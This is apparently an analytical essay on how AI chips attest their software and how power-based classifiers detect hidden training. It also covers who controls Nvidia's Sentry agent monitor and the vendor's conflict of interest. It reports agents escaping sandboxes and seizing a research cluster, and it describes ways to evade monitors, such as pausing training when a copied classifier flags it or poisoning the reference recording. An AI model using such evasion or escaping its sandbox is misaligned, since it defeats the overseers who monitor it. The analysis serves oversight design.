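A mismatch does not stop anything by itself, so designers usually withhold something the machine needs, such as a decryption key, until it passes attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes rented machines whose disks stay encrypted until a separate key server accepts the machines' measurements. In Nvidia's *Attestation* guide for confidential containers, a verifier checks evidence from both the main processor and the AI chip before it releases the key to an encrypted model. If the shop's model were encrypted this way, a cloud company that swapped in a laxer sandbox could not run the model in it. AMD's chips can also block an altered virtual machine from starting, if the customer has signed the expected value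 beforehand.

### What a valid report proves

A report with a valid signature and the number 943 proves that a genuine chip loaded these three programs, unaltered and in this order. The AMD primer describes the measurement as "an identity, not a behavioural assertion", so OpenAI's sandbox could have passed this check in July despite its flaws.

The report also describes only the moment of loading, so the record stays at 943 even if an attacker takes over the operating system an hour later. AMD's launch measurement leaves out files the machine reads from disk after it starts and code it downloads. The primer describes a common arrangement in which the measurement covers the core of the operating system. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, warns that the measurement does not account for the operating system or the main file system. Both can be right, because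 the coverage depends on which components the machine receives at launch.

Intel's equivalent has five registers for measurements, and software can add to four of them while the machine runs. This helps verify programs that load late but are known in advance. It would help much less with an agent, which writes new scripts as it works. The machine could measure every script, but the verifier would have no expected value to compare the measurement with.

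Live edits to an OpenShell policy cause a similar problem. Unless the system also measures each version of the policy, the shop could receive a valid report about a sandbox that now lets the agent upload code.

Attestation is least useful for checking what an agent decides to do. A verifier could hash a model's weights to establish exactly which model is running, but the same model behaves differently in different runs. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in some test runs and not in others, and the hash of its weights would have been the same in all of them.

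Confidential computing can interfere with monitoring, because the encryption that prevents a server's owner from reading a virtual machine's memory normally also blocks a memory reader such as Nvidia's Argus. Running an agent inside a confidential virtual machine could therefore make its software easier to verify through attestation but its activity harder to monitor. Newer AMD processors let a virtual machine give a chosen device access to its private memory. This might resolve the conflict, but the monitor would then depend on the virtual machine it monitors to grant that access.

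Researchers have also broken attestation on chips now in use, so a valid signature is strong evidence but not certainty.

### What Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Arm offer

Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, produce signed reports that a verifier can check, a process called attestation. Nvidia's public documents leave much of the mechanism unexplained, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100 GPU. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. Each report holds 64 records, with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, and the verifier compares these records with a list of allowed values that Nvidia has signed.

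Nvidia's *GPU Claims* page lists items such as the driver version, the firmware version and whether the measurements matched. A customer can use these to confirm that the GPU is genuine and properly set up, but not to identify which AI model it is running. They also don't cover the agent's sandbox, which runs on a different processor.

Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes two verifiers that customers can choose between. One is a cloud service that examines the evidence and returns a signed result, and the other is software that customers run locally. Both compare the evidence with Nvidia's reference values. The cloud service also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, according to the privacy notice in Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service.

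The DPU is the more important processor for a buyer of Sentry. Nvidia also publishes reference values for its network devices. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that these values describe a device's hardware and firmware in a draft format from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. A customer could use them to confirm that a device runs authentic firmware, but would also need expected values for Sentry's software and policy to confirm that Sentry is running on the device with the agreed rules.

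Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects whole virtual machines. An Intel service issues the certificates that tie a key to a particular server, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025). Intel also runs a verification service, Trust Authority. In June 2025 Intel made it free for customers of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud, but did not offer support to customers of other clouds. Customers can also run their own verifier with DCAP, a toolkit Intel supplies, though they still need Intel's certificates. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing TDX attestation as needing an online exchange with Intel. Customers with their own verifier are also less exposed if Intel closes a service, as it did with an older one in April 2025.

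AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines but leaves more of the verification to the customer. AMD publishes certificates and a list of revoked keys on a public server, and customers can do every step on their own computers. The primer advises them to keep a copy of AMD's root certificate instead of downloading it each time, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. AMD keeps the private key for the real root certificate.

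Arm is in a different position because it has licensed designs to other companies for most of its history. Awad's *Announcing Arm AGI CPU* presented Arm's first processor of its own in March 2026. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) isolates virtual machines in "realms", and the company that makes a chip to this design normally supplies the chip's keys. Arm also started Veraison, which provides open-source software for building verification services, so no single company has to run them.

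Few customers could use any of this in 2026. No production cloud offered Arm's CCA at the start of the year, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026). In November Google chose AMD processors to host its first confidential AI chip, although it has its own Arm-based processor. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggested that Google likely did so because its audited software for confidential computing ran only on the x86 processors that Intel and AMD make.

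| | Nvidia GPUs | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip measures | GPU firmware and configuration | A virtual machine at launch, plus later additions | A virtual machine at launch | A realm at launch, plus later additions |
| Who holds the root key | Nvidia | Intel | AMD | Normally the company that makes the chip |
| Who runs the verifier | Nvidia or the customer | Intel or the customer | The customer or a service it chooses | Anyone who builds one |
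| What an outsider still needs from the vendor | Certificates and reference values | Certificates | Certificates | Certificates from the chip's maker |

In all four cases, an outsider can do the calculations independently but must rely on the vendor's keys. If a chip maker certified a false key, signatures made with it would pass every check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists trust in the vendor's keys as one requirement of Nvidia's method.

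Even in servers with chips from two companies, each company verifies its own chip. Intel describes a machine with its own processor and an Nvidia GPU as having "two independent verifiers", Intel's service and Nvidia's. The services are independent of each other, but neither provides a second opinion on the other company's chip. A draft standard by Xia and Yu (2026), *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, would combine the two results into one statement for machines in Microsoft's cloud. That would be convenient for customers, but each company would still vouch for its own chip.

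Verification depends most on a single company when that company also sells the monitor. With Sentry, Nvidia makes the DPU, certifies its key and publishes the expected values for its firmware. If Nvidia approved a faulty firmware version by mistake, every machine that ran it would pass verification without anyone forging a signature.

### Telling training from inference

Attestation does not reveal what a machine is doing, so some researchers have tried to infer it from physical signs such as power use. Most of them intend these methods for governments. For example, a treaty might forbid companies to train very large models but allow inference, which means running existing ones. Inspectors would then need to tell training from inference without reading anyone's code or data.

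This work belongs to a wider group of proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that let someone check or restrict how a chip is used. Other examples are location checks and remote shutdown. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites two early reports from January 2024. One, by Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, covered the use of on-chip mechanisms to manage national security risks. The other, by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, looked for technical features that could justify exempting some chips from American export controls.

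By 2026 researchers had moved on to experiments. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data flow in and out of the chip. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Training is physically distinguishable because it has to calculate corrections to the model as well as its output, which takes about three times as much computation for the same text.

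Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training runs and retrained the classifier to detect them. In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier. One trick was to run a copy of it and pause training whenever the copy began to classify the activity as training. Attacks of this kind evaded the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. Once retrained on some of these attacks, it detected 43 to 87 per cent of runs that used a trick absent from its training data.

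Even if nobody disguises training, a classifier with 98 per cent accuracy would raise many false alarms in continuous use. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, so at that rate a GPU that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day, and a data centre with 10,000 such GPUs about 880,000. An inspector could demand stronger evidence before acting, but would then miss more real training.

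The readings also pass through software that the operator may control, so Rahman and Tajdari require a protected way to read them, a signature from a key in the hardware, and proof that nobody has replaced the classifier. In practice this means attestation, so the classifier depends on the vendor's root of trust as well.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that dependence by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power as the chip updated the model. The most effective disguise mixed small updates into a lot of inference. A classifier that had not been trained on this disguise caught only 48 to 88 per cent of such recordings,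 depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. An inspector who owns the probe needs no key from Nvidia, but does need access to the machine and probably a continuing presence in the building.

### Checking work against a declaration

These classifiers have to learn what forbidden work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that instead learns the work the operator has declared and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 that ran a single small model. The monitor learned only from inference and idle time, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically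 within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are impressive for a small experiment, but they depend on a reference recording that contains only declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 windows of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to them made the monitor miss the best-hidden training run completely, without causing extra alarms on declared work that might have exposed the problem. An operator who can influence the recording can therefore disable the monitor without tampering with the monitor itself. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly run known training, hidden the way a cheating operator would hide it, to check whether the alarm goes off.

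The experiments that used real hardware covered at most eight GPUs at a time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power use of a whole data centre, but they used simulated data.

### Why none of this identifies an agent's conduct

None of these experiments tried to distinguish a harmful agent from a well-behaved one, and there is little reason to think their methods could. When the shop's agent queries its model for the next step, the GPU performs inference whether the reply corrects the sales tax or contains an attack on another company's server. A GPU in a data centre also commonly handles requests from many users at once, so its power draw reflects their combined work. The agent's commands run mostly on the main processor, where a probe on the GPU cannot detect them.

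More detailed records would help only a little. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier system, WAVE, that used records of individual GPU calculations to distinguish families of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. WAVE made the work take 13 to 54 times as long and identified only the kind of model, not what the model wrote.

AI agents act, and can do damage, during inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that most hardware proposals instead deal with training, on the assumption that dangerous abilities arise there. It adds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for inference.

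A power monitor might still catch an agent that started a different kind of job. If an agent took over a GPU declared for inference and began training a model on it, Kimpson's method could plausibly raise an alarm within seconds. The method would be much less useful in a research cluster like the one that OpenAI's agents took over in July, because researchers routinely train models there and an agent's training run could look like another experiment.

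## Who can order a workload stopped

An alarm about a hidden training run is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. Sentry can quarantine an agent on its own, so whoever controls Sentry decides whether the online shop's agent can work. A mistaken stop could leave the shop charging double tax all weekend, and an intruder with the power to order stops could halt every agent in a company.

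### Policy, updates, records and override

Control of a watchdog consists of four powers, which different organisations can hold. The first is writing the policy, since whoever writes it can stop an agent by deleting the rule that lets it reach its model. The second is signing software updates, a less visible but broader power, because the DPU accepts only code with a valid signature and new code could change how it applies every policy. The third is receiving the records, which show that an agent misbehaved or that someone stopped it. The fourth is an override, which lets its holder lift a quarantine or impose one by hand.

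If the shop's staff choose when to install new versions of Sentry, they can refuse a signed update from Nvidia. If the DPU installs signed updates automatically, Nvidia could change the watchdog overnight. A shop that refuses updates would also miss repairs to known flaws, so most customers would probably install nearly everything.

Contracts differ, but the powers would usually fall roughly like this:

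| Holder | Policy | Updates | Records | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with its own servers | Writes it | Chooses when to install them | Receives them | Can lift or impose a stop |
| Cloud company | Writes the rules for the DPU | Installs them on rented servers | Receives those from the DPU | Can cut off a customer's agent |
| Chip maker | Supplies tools and defaults | Signs the firmware | Receives what customers or a managed service send | None, unless the software accepts its commands |
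| Government | Can set legal minimums | Usually none | Can demand them | Can order the others to act |

An operator with its own servers controls almost everything except the signing key. That is reassuring for the shop, but for an AI laboratory it is also a weakness, because the staff running a test could lift a quarantine that interrupts it, as OpenAI's staff might have done in July. A laboratory could reduce this risk by giving the power to lift quarantines to a security team that doesn't run the experiments.

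If the shop rents its hardware instead of owning it, the cloud company commonly controls the DPU, because it uses the DPU to separate customers from one another. The shop would then write the OpenShell policy for its agent, the cloud company would write Sentry's, and a request would have to satisfy both. Suppose that at two in the morning the agent's tests send thousands of requests to a payment company's test server, and Sentry's classifier wrongly flags them as an attack. The shop could not lift the quarantine itself and would have to wait for the cloud company's support desk. If the agent really were attacking the payment company, the same arrangement would stop it while the shop's staff slept.

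Chip makers can influence these decisions without any technical switch. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia requires neoclouds, newer cloud companies that rent out its chips, to name their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any GPUs. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre runs late. The account comes from The Information, a news site, and Nvidia declined to comment. This leverage works over months, so it could not stop an agent immediately. But a neocloud waiting for its next shipment would find it hard to refuse if Nvidia asked it to switch on a monitor.

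Governments mostly act through the other three. Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department has required a licence from overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. Refusing a licence would end those customers' workloads, as a quarantine would, but more slowly and with a chance to object.

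### The H20 dispute and Nvidia's 2025 statement

Nvidia took a public position on remote control more than a year before it announced Sentry. In late July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company and demanded documents about alleged vulnerabilities in the H20, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*. The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China under American export rules. According to Kicevski (2025), in *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*, the regulator summoned Nvidia after the United States had lifted its restrictions on the chip, and wanted to know whether the chip contained hidden access points.

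Nvidia was also under pressure in Washington, where a bill to verify the location of exported chips had been before Congress since May. So while it had to persuade Chinese officials that its chips had no remote controls, it also had to persuade American lawmakers that such controls should not be added.

David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, replied to both on 5 August in a company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) treated the reply as a repeat of an earlier denial.

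On security, Reber argued that any built-in control creates a single point of failure that hostile actors will try to exploit. Reber cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government access through stored copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip that allowed tampering, and users trusted it less because they knew the government had access.

A second argument was about ownership. Reber compared a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides that the owner shouldn't be driving. Reber objected to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent" but accepted optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that lets people find or erase a lost phone.

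The Clipper comparison is a strong argument against a secret or universal off switch, but a much weaker one against location checks, which need not give anyone access to a customer's data or the ability to turn off a chip. To settle the Chinese regulator's question, someone the regulator trusts would have to examine the chip's design and firmware, since even a firm denial would not be enough.

### From optional location software to a condition of business

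Four months later Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that shows customers how their GPUs are performing across data centres. It could also indicate which country a chip was in. The tool was optional and fitted the exception Reber had made. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia offers it free as a managed service and that the code is open-source.

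The software estimates location partly from communication delay, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. The general method relies on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server sends a question and the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds,

*distance to the chip ≤ 100 × t kilometres*

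because the signal has to travel both ways. A server in Singapore that gets a reply in 2 milliseconds knows the chip is within 200 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, since a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can add delay, which makes a chip look farther away, but cannot remove it. The chip has to sign the reply with its own key, or a different machine near the server could answer in its place.

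The method can distinguish Singapore from China, but not always from neighboring Malaysia. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without giving a start date, that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which by then covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The records support audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg described the wider overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance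 push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

Nvidia advertises Fleet Intelligence as a way to map a customer's GPUs, monitor their health and check their integrity. Nothing in its description suggests that the software can switch a chip off. A neocloud still knows about the software and agrees to it, but now only as it would agree to any other condition of getting chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use the tool would help win approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

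### Where the Chip Security Act stands

Congress may soon turn part of this arrangement into law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The *Chip Security Act* page on wtfvote.us gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

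By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passage but was not law. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to put it into the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not yet released the final text.

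The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The definition, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Regular audits at the customer's site would qualify, as would checks that use communication delay to estimate a chip's location, and the department would choose which to require. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler could borrow or move chips before the inspectors came. This is a fair criticism, and one reason to combine audits with a technical check.

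Industry has disputed whether the technical checks would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives privately reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it hard to argue that the requirements are outright infeasible.

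Supporters say that the Act would forbid kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause from a 2025 version. The clause bars any reading of the Act that would require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.) This wording is narrower than the group's summary. It would stop the Commerce Department from demanding a kill switch under this Act, but not a chip maker from adding one. The final text may differ.

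Of the four powers, the Act would mainly give the government records. Chip makers would have to report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill. None of this would show officials what an agent was doing or let them stop it.

### Whether selling Sentry contradicts the 2025 statement

When Nvidia announced Sentry, some of the press described it in the very terms that Reber had rejected. The headline of Lacsina (2026), *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, is an example, although the article itself calls the system a safety net "rather than a universal 'off switch'". Reber objected to a combination of features, and Sentry as Nvidia presents it differs on each of them:

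| What Reber objected to | Sentry as presented | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can use the control remotely | The operator sets the rules | Nvidia can send commands to a running Sentry |
| The user does not know or consent | Buyers choose it | Nvidia or a government makes it compulsory |
| The control is a permanent part of the chip | It is software on a DPU | The server cannot reach its model without it |
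| The control disables a GPU | It quarantines an agent | The same command can cut off whole servers |

On this reading, Nvidia has been consistent. A company that buys a monitoring system, writes its rules and can turn it off has bought a better way to stop its own workloads.

The objection is that Nvidia still supplies the chip, the software and the updates, so it could add a remote command later, or a government could order it to. The word "user" is also ambiguous. When the shop rents its server, the cloud company is the one that consents to Sentry, so the shop can lose control of its own agent without agreeing to this and may never hear of Sentry. A hire-car firm that can control its cars remotely is in a similar position, and many drivers would accept that if the contract mentioned it.

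Reber's security argument applies to Sentry no matter who consents to the stops, because an intruder with the operator's credentials could order them. Nvidia can answer that an operator can patch or reconfigure software, whereas a hardwired flaw lasts as long as the chip. Being able to fix the software reduces the danger but does not remove it. Nvidia was right in 2025 that a stop control attracts attackers, so a buyer should protect Sentry's management system against them.

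A few facts would settle most of the dispute. Buyers need to know whether Sentry accepts commands from anyone but the operator, whether it keeps working without a connection to Nvidia, and whether they can refuse an update or install software signed by someone else. They also need to know where its records go by default and who can lift a quarantine.

Nvidia's published material only partly shows who can order a workload stopped. OpenShell's public code covers only the sandbox, and the reference values for DPU firmware don't show who else can give the device orders. For Sentry, the summary of Nvidia's launch post lists "shared responsibility" among laboratories, businesses and hardware providers as a principle, but does not assign the update key, the records or the override to any of them. Buyers should look for those details in Sentry's technical documentation and have them written into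 the contract. They can test for themselves whether the watchdog still enforces the policy when all traffic between the DPU and Nvidia is blocked.

Nvidia argued in the same post that the internet did not become safe by "requiring that web developers promise to be good". Buyers can reasonably apply that standard to Nvidia and ask for controls that would hold even if the company changed its mind. Sentry as presented does not contradict the 2025 statement, largely because it is optional, but Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for some customers in less than a year.

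## How the seller's income can affect the monitor

Nvidia gives OpenShell away and makes its money on the machines that run it. Many companies do this, and there is nothing wrong with it in itself. But it gives Nvidia a conflict of interest, because its income grows with the number of agents its customers run, and its monitor is meant to stop some of those agents.

### How a free product earns money

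OpenShell is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use, change or resell the code without paying Nvidia. Ashley (2026) pointed out in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* that other companies' coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, run inside it unmodified. Ashley, an analyst whose firm discloses work for companies named in the article, argued that wide adoption would give Nvidia control of the boundary that restricts agents built on its competitors' models.

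The optional watchdog, Sentry, needs Nvidia's BlueField hardware, which every Vera Rubin system already contains. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Sentry has no published price, so it looks more like a reason to choose Nvidia's servers over another maker's than a separate source of income.

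Nvidia also sells processors when security companies sell detection that runs on them. Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Fortinet already build on BlueField and Nvidia's other security products, as Kerravala (2026) described in *Nvidia built the AI factory*. On 1 December, Nvidia published its list of OpenShell adopters in the same announcement as a new server for agents, and promised in the headline to make agents both faster and safer.

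*NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) lists energy providers among the more than 100 organisations that backed the platform at its launch. Energy providers have no obvious expertise in containing software, but they sell the electricity that agents use.

Monitoring also creates computing work of its own. When AI models check what agents do, they add "another inference workload that did not previously exist", as Brad Gastwirth of the firm Circular Technology put it in Bomey's article. A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose that the seller's revenue is proportional to what customers spend on computing for agents. Checking adds a fraction *m* to that spending, and the monitor's findings lead customers to run a fraction *d* fewer agents. Revenue changes by a factor of

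*(1 − d)(1 + m)*

and so rises as long as *d* is less than *m*/(1 + *m*). If checking adds 5 per cent, the seller comes out ahead unless the findings reduce the use of agents by more than about 4.8 per cent. If the monitor instead reassures customers enough to run 20 per cent more agents, revenue rises by 26 per cent, and the checking itself accounts for only 6 points of that. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that Nvidia has much more to gain from customers' confidence in agents than from the extra work of checking them.

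### Nvidia's stakes beyond the monitor

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and made a net profit of $65.3 billion. Its data-centre business, which sells computing and networking equipment, brought in $107.6 billion, or 93 per cent of the total. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, divides the data-centre revenue by customer. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, while smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year before.

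Nvidia has also made large supply commitments in expectation of growth. In the same quarter, these rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Its cost of sales that quarter was about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate. If customers lost confidence in agents and bought fewer machines, Nvidia could be left with orders it no longer needed.

Unsurprisingly, Nvidia has resisted calls to slow AI development. Bomey reported that Jensen Huang, the company's founder and then its chief executive, dismissed warnings from people in the industry as fearmongering. Huang has since stepped down, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, is running Nvidia for now, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In its launch post for the safety platform, Nvidia responded to the debate about pace by calling for faster safety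 research, and argued that security had allowed internet innovation to accelerate.

This also makes Sentry part of a political argument, which is that there is less reason to slow the development of models if outside controls can contain agents. Nvidia may well be right about that, even if it profits from the view. But if Sentry kept detecting serious escapes, the findings would weaken Nvidia's case to lawmakers as well as to customers.

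Nvidia makes a related case through the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 companies and foundations it formed to build and share open security tools. Nvidia's founding statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, lists Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Intel and Hugging Face among the first partners. It does not list OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents of the summer.

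In its statement, the alliance asks policymakers to treat open models, whose weights anyone can download, as defensive assets, and warns against "blanket restrictions" on the most capable ones. Its best evidence is the July break-in, when commercial AI tools could not tell attackers from defenders and blocked Hugging Face's forensic work, so the company ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own servers instead. This shows a real advantage of open models, but it is a single case, and the alliance concedes that attackers can misuse such models too. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favour open models. Any company with suitable chips can run one, which gives Nvidia more potential buyers than it would have if a few laboratories ran everything.

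Buying Hugging Face would extend Nvidia's interests further. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September an agreement to buy it for $12,930,300,000, about 18 days of Nvidia's profit at the latest quarter's rate. Nvidia's November results still described the purchase as an announced agreement. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and hosts more than 3 million models. Huang promised that it would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Owning the platform could make Nvidia a more careful seller of monitors, because it would directly bear the losses from the next attack there.

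### The argument for a conflict of interest

The worry about Nvidia and its monitor rests on three premises:

1. The seller earns more when agents spread.
2. The seller chooses what the monitor detects and reports.
3. Buyers cannot easily judge how good the monitor is.

If all three hold, the seller can profit from a monitor tuned differently than buyers would want, and buyers may never notice.

Judging by its accounts, Nvidia almost certainly gains when the use of agents grows, although the accounts do not separate agents from chatbots or model training. Its income depends much less on any single monitoring decision. Nvidia sells most of its hardware outright, so it has usually already been paid for a server whose agent is quarantined. A company that charges for each request to its model loses income as soon as an agent stops, whereas the effect on Nvidia would come later, through the reputation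 of agents in general. Nvidia therefore seems unlikely to interfere deliberately with a particular alarm, and a gradual bias in the product's design seems more plausible.

The seller only partly chooses what the monitor detects. Operators write the policy, but somebody also has to decide what Sentry's classifiers should treat as suspicious. Nvidia calls the problem "agent drift", which Abinaya explains as an agent moving away from the operator's original instructions because of things like ambiguous prompts, bugs, missing tools or long tasks.

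By that definition, the online shop's agent has drifted if it starts probing a payment company to make its tests pass, but not if the shop told it to probe the company. This is a sensible definition for a product that operators buy, but the payment company would want a broader one.

Nvidia also has some say in how a finding reaches the public when the fault lies in its own products. In 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that allowed code to escape from its container. Kerravala called this kind of flaw an industry-wide risk because Nvidia's code underlies nearly every AI workload. Suppose Sentry catches an agent using a similar flaw, and the customer reports it to Nvidia. Nvidia would have to choose between warning everyone at once and keeping quiet while it prepares a fix. Some delay is normal because an early warning also informs attackers,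 so an outsider would struggle to tell a responsible delay from a self-interested one.

A seller could also be stricter with some agents than with others. Nvidia develops its own open models, Nemotron, and bundles them with OpenShell in a package called NemoClaw. OpenShell includes a privacy router, which decides whether a request goes to a model on the customer's machines or to an outside one such as Claude. The customer's policy governs that choice, but many customers keep the defaults, and defaults that favoured local models would favour Nemotron. Ashley does not accuse Nvidia of this. Comparing how often the system blocks or redirects different companies' agents on the same tasks would reveal any such bias.

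The premise about buyers is the strongest of the three. A monitor's false alarms are obvious because they interrupt work, but the operator learns of a miss only if the harm comes to light in some other way. Suppose an operator's agents do four harmful things in a year and the monitor catches two. The operator sees two successes and no failures, the same record a perfect monitor would have produced if there had been only two harmful acts. Staged attacks can reveal some misses, but they test only the tricks the testers thought of. In March, Ashley said OpenShell still lacked two kinds of proof, one of which was independent security audits. Sentry has no published tests either.

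An incentive changes a product only when it reaches the people who design it, and an engineer who works on Sentry may never think about chip sales. But customer complaints could have the same effect. Each needless interruption angers a customer, and the team responds by making the monitor a little less sensitive. Nobody complains about a missed attack that goes undiscovered, so there is no equivalent pressure to make the monitor more sensitive. After a few years, it could miss many attacks even though nobody decided that it should.

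This would happen even to a seller with no financial stake in chips. Nvidia's other income adds to the pressure, because a monitor that raises many alerts makes agents look troublesome and dangerous.

### Why most alarms are false

How sensitive a monitor should be depends partly on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose a large operator's agents take 10 million actions a day, and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. These figures, like the costs below, are illustrative and do not describe Sentry.

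| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

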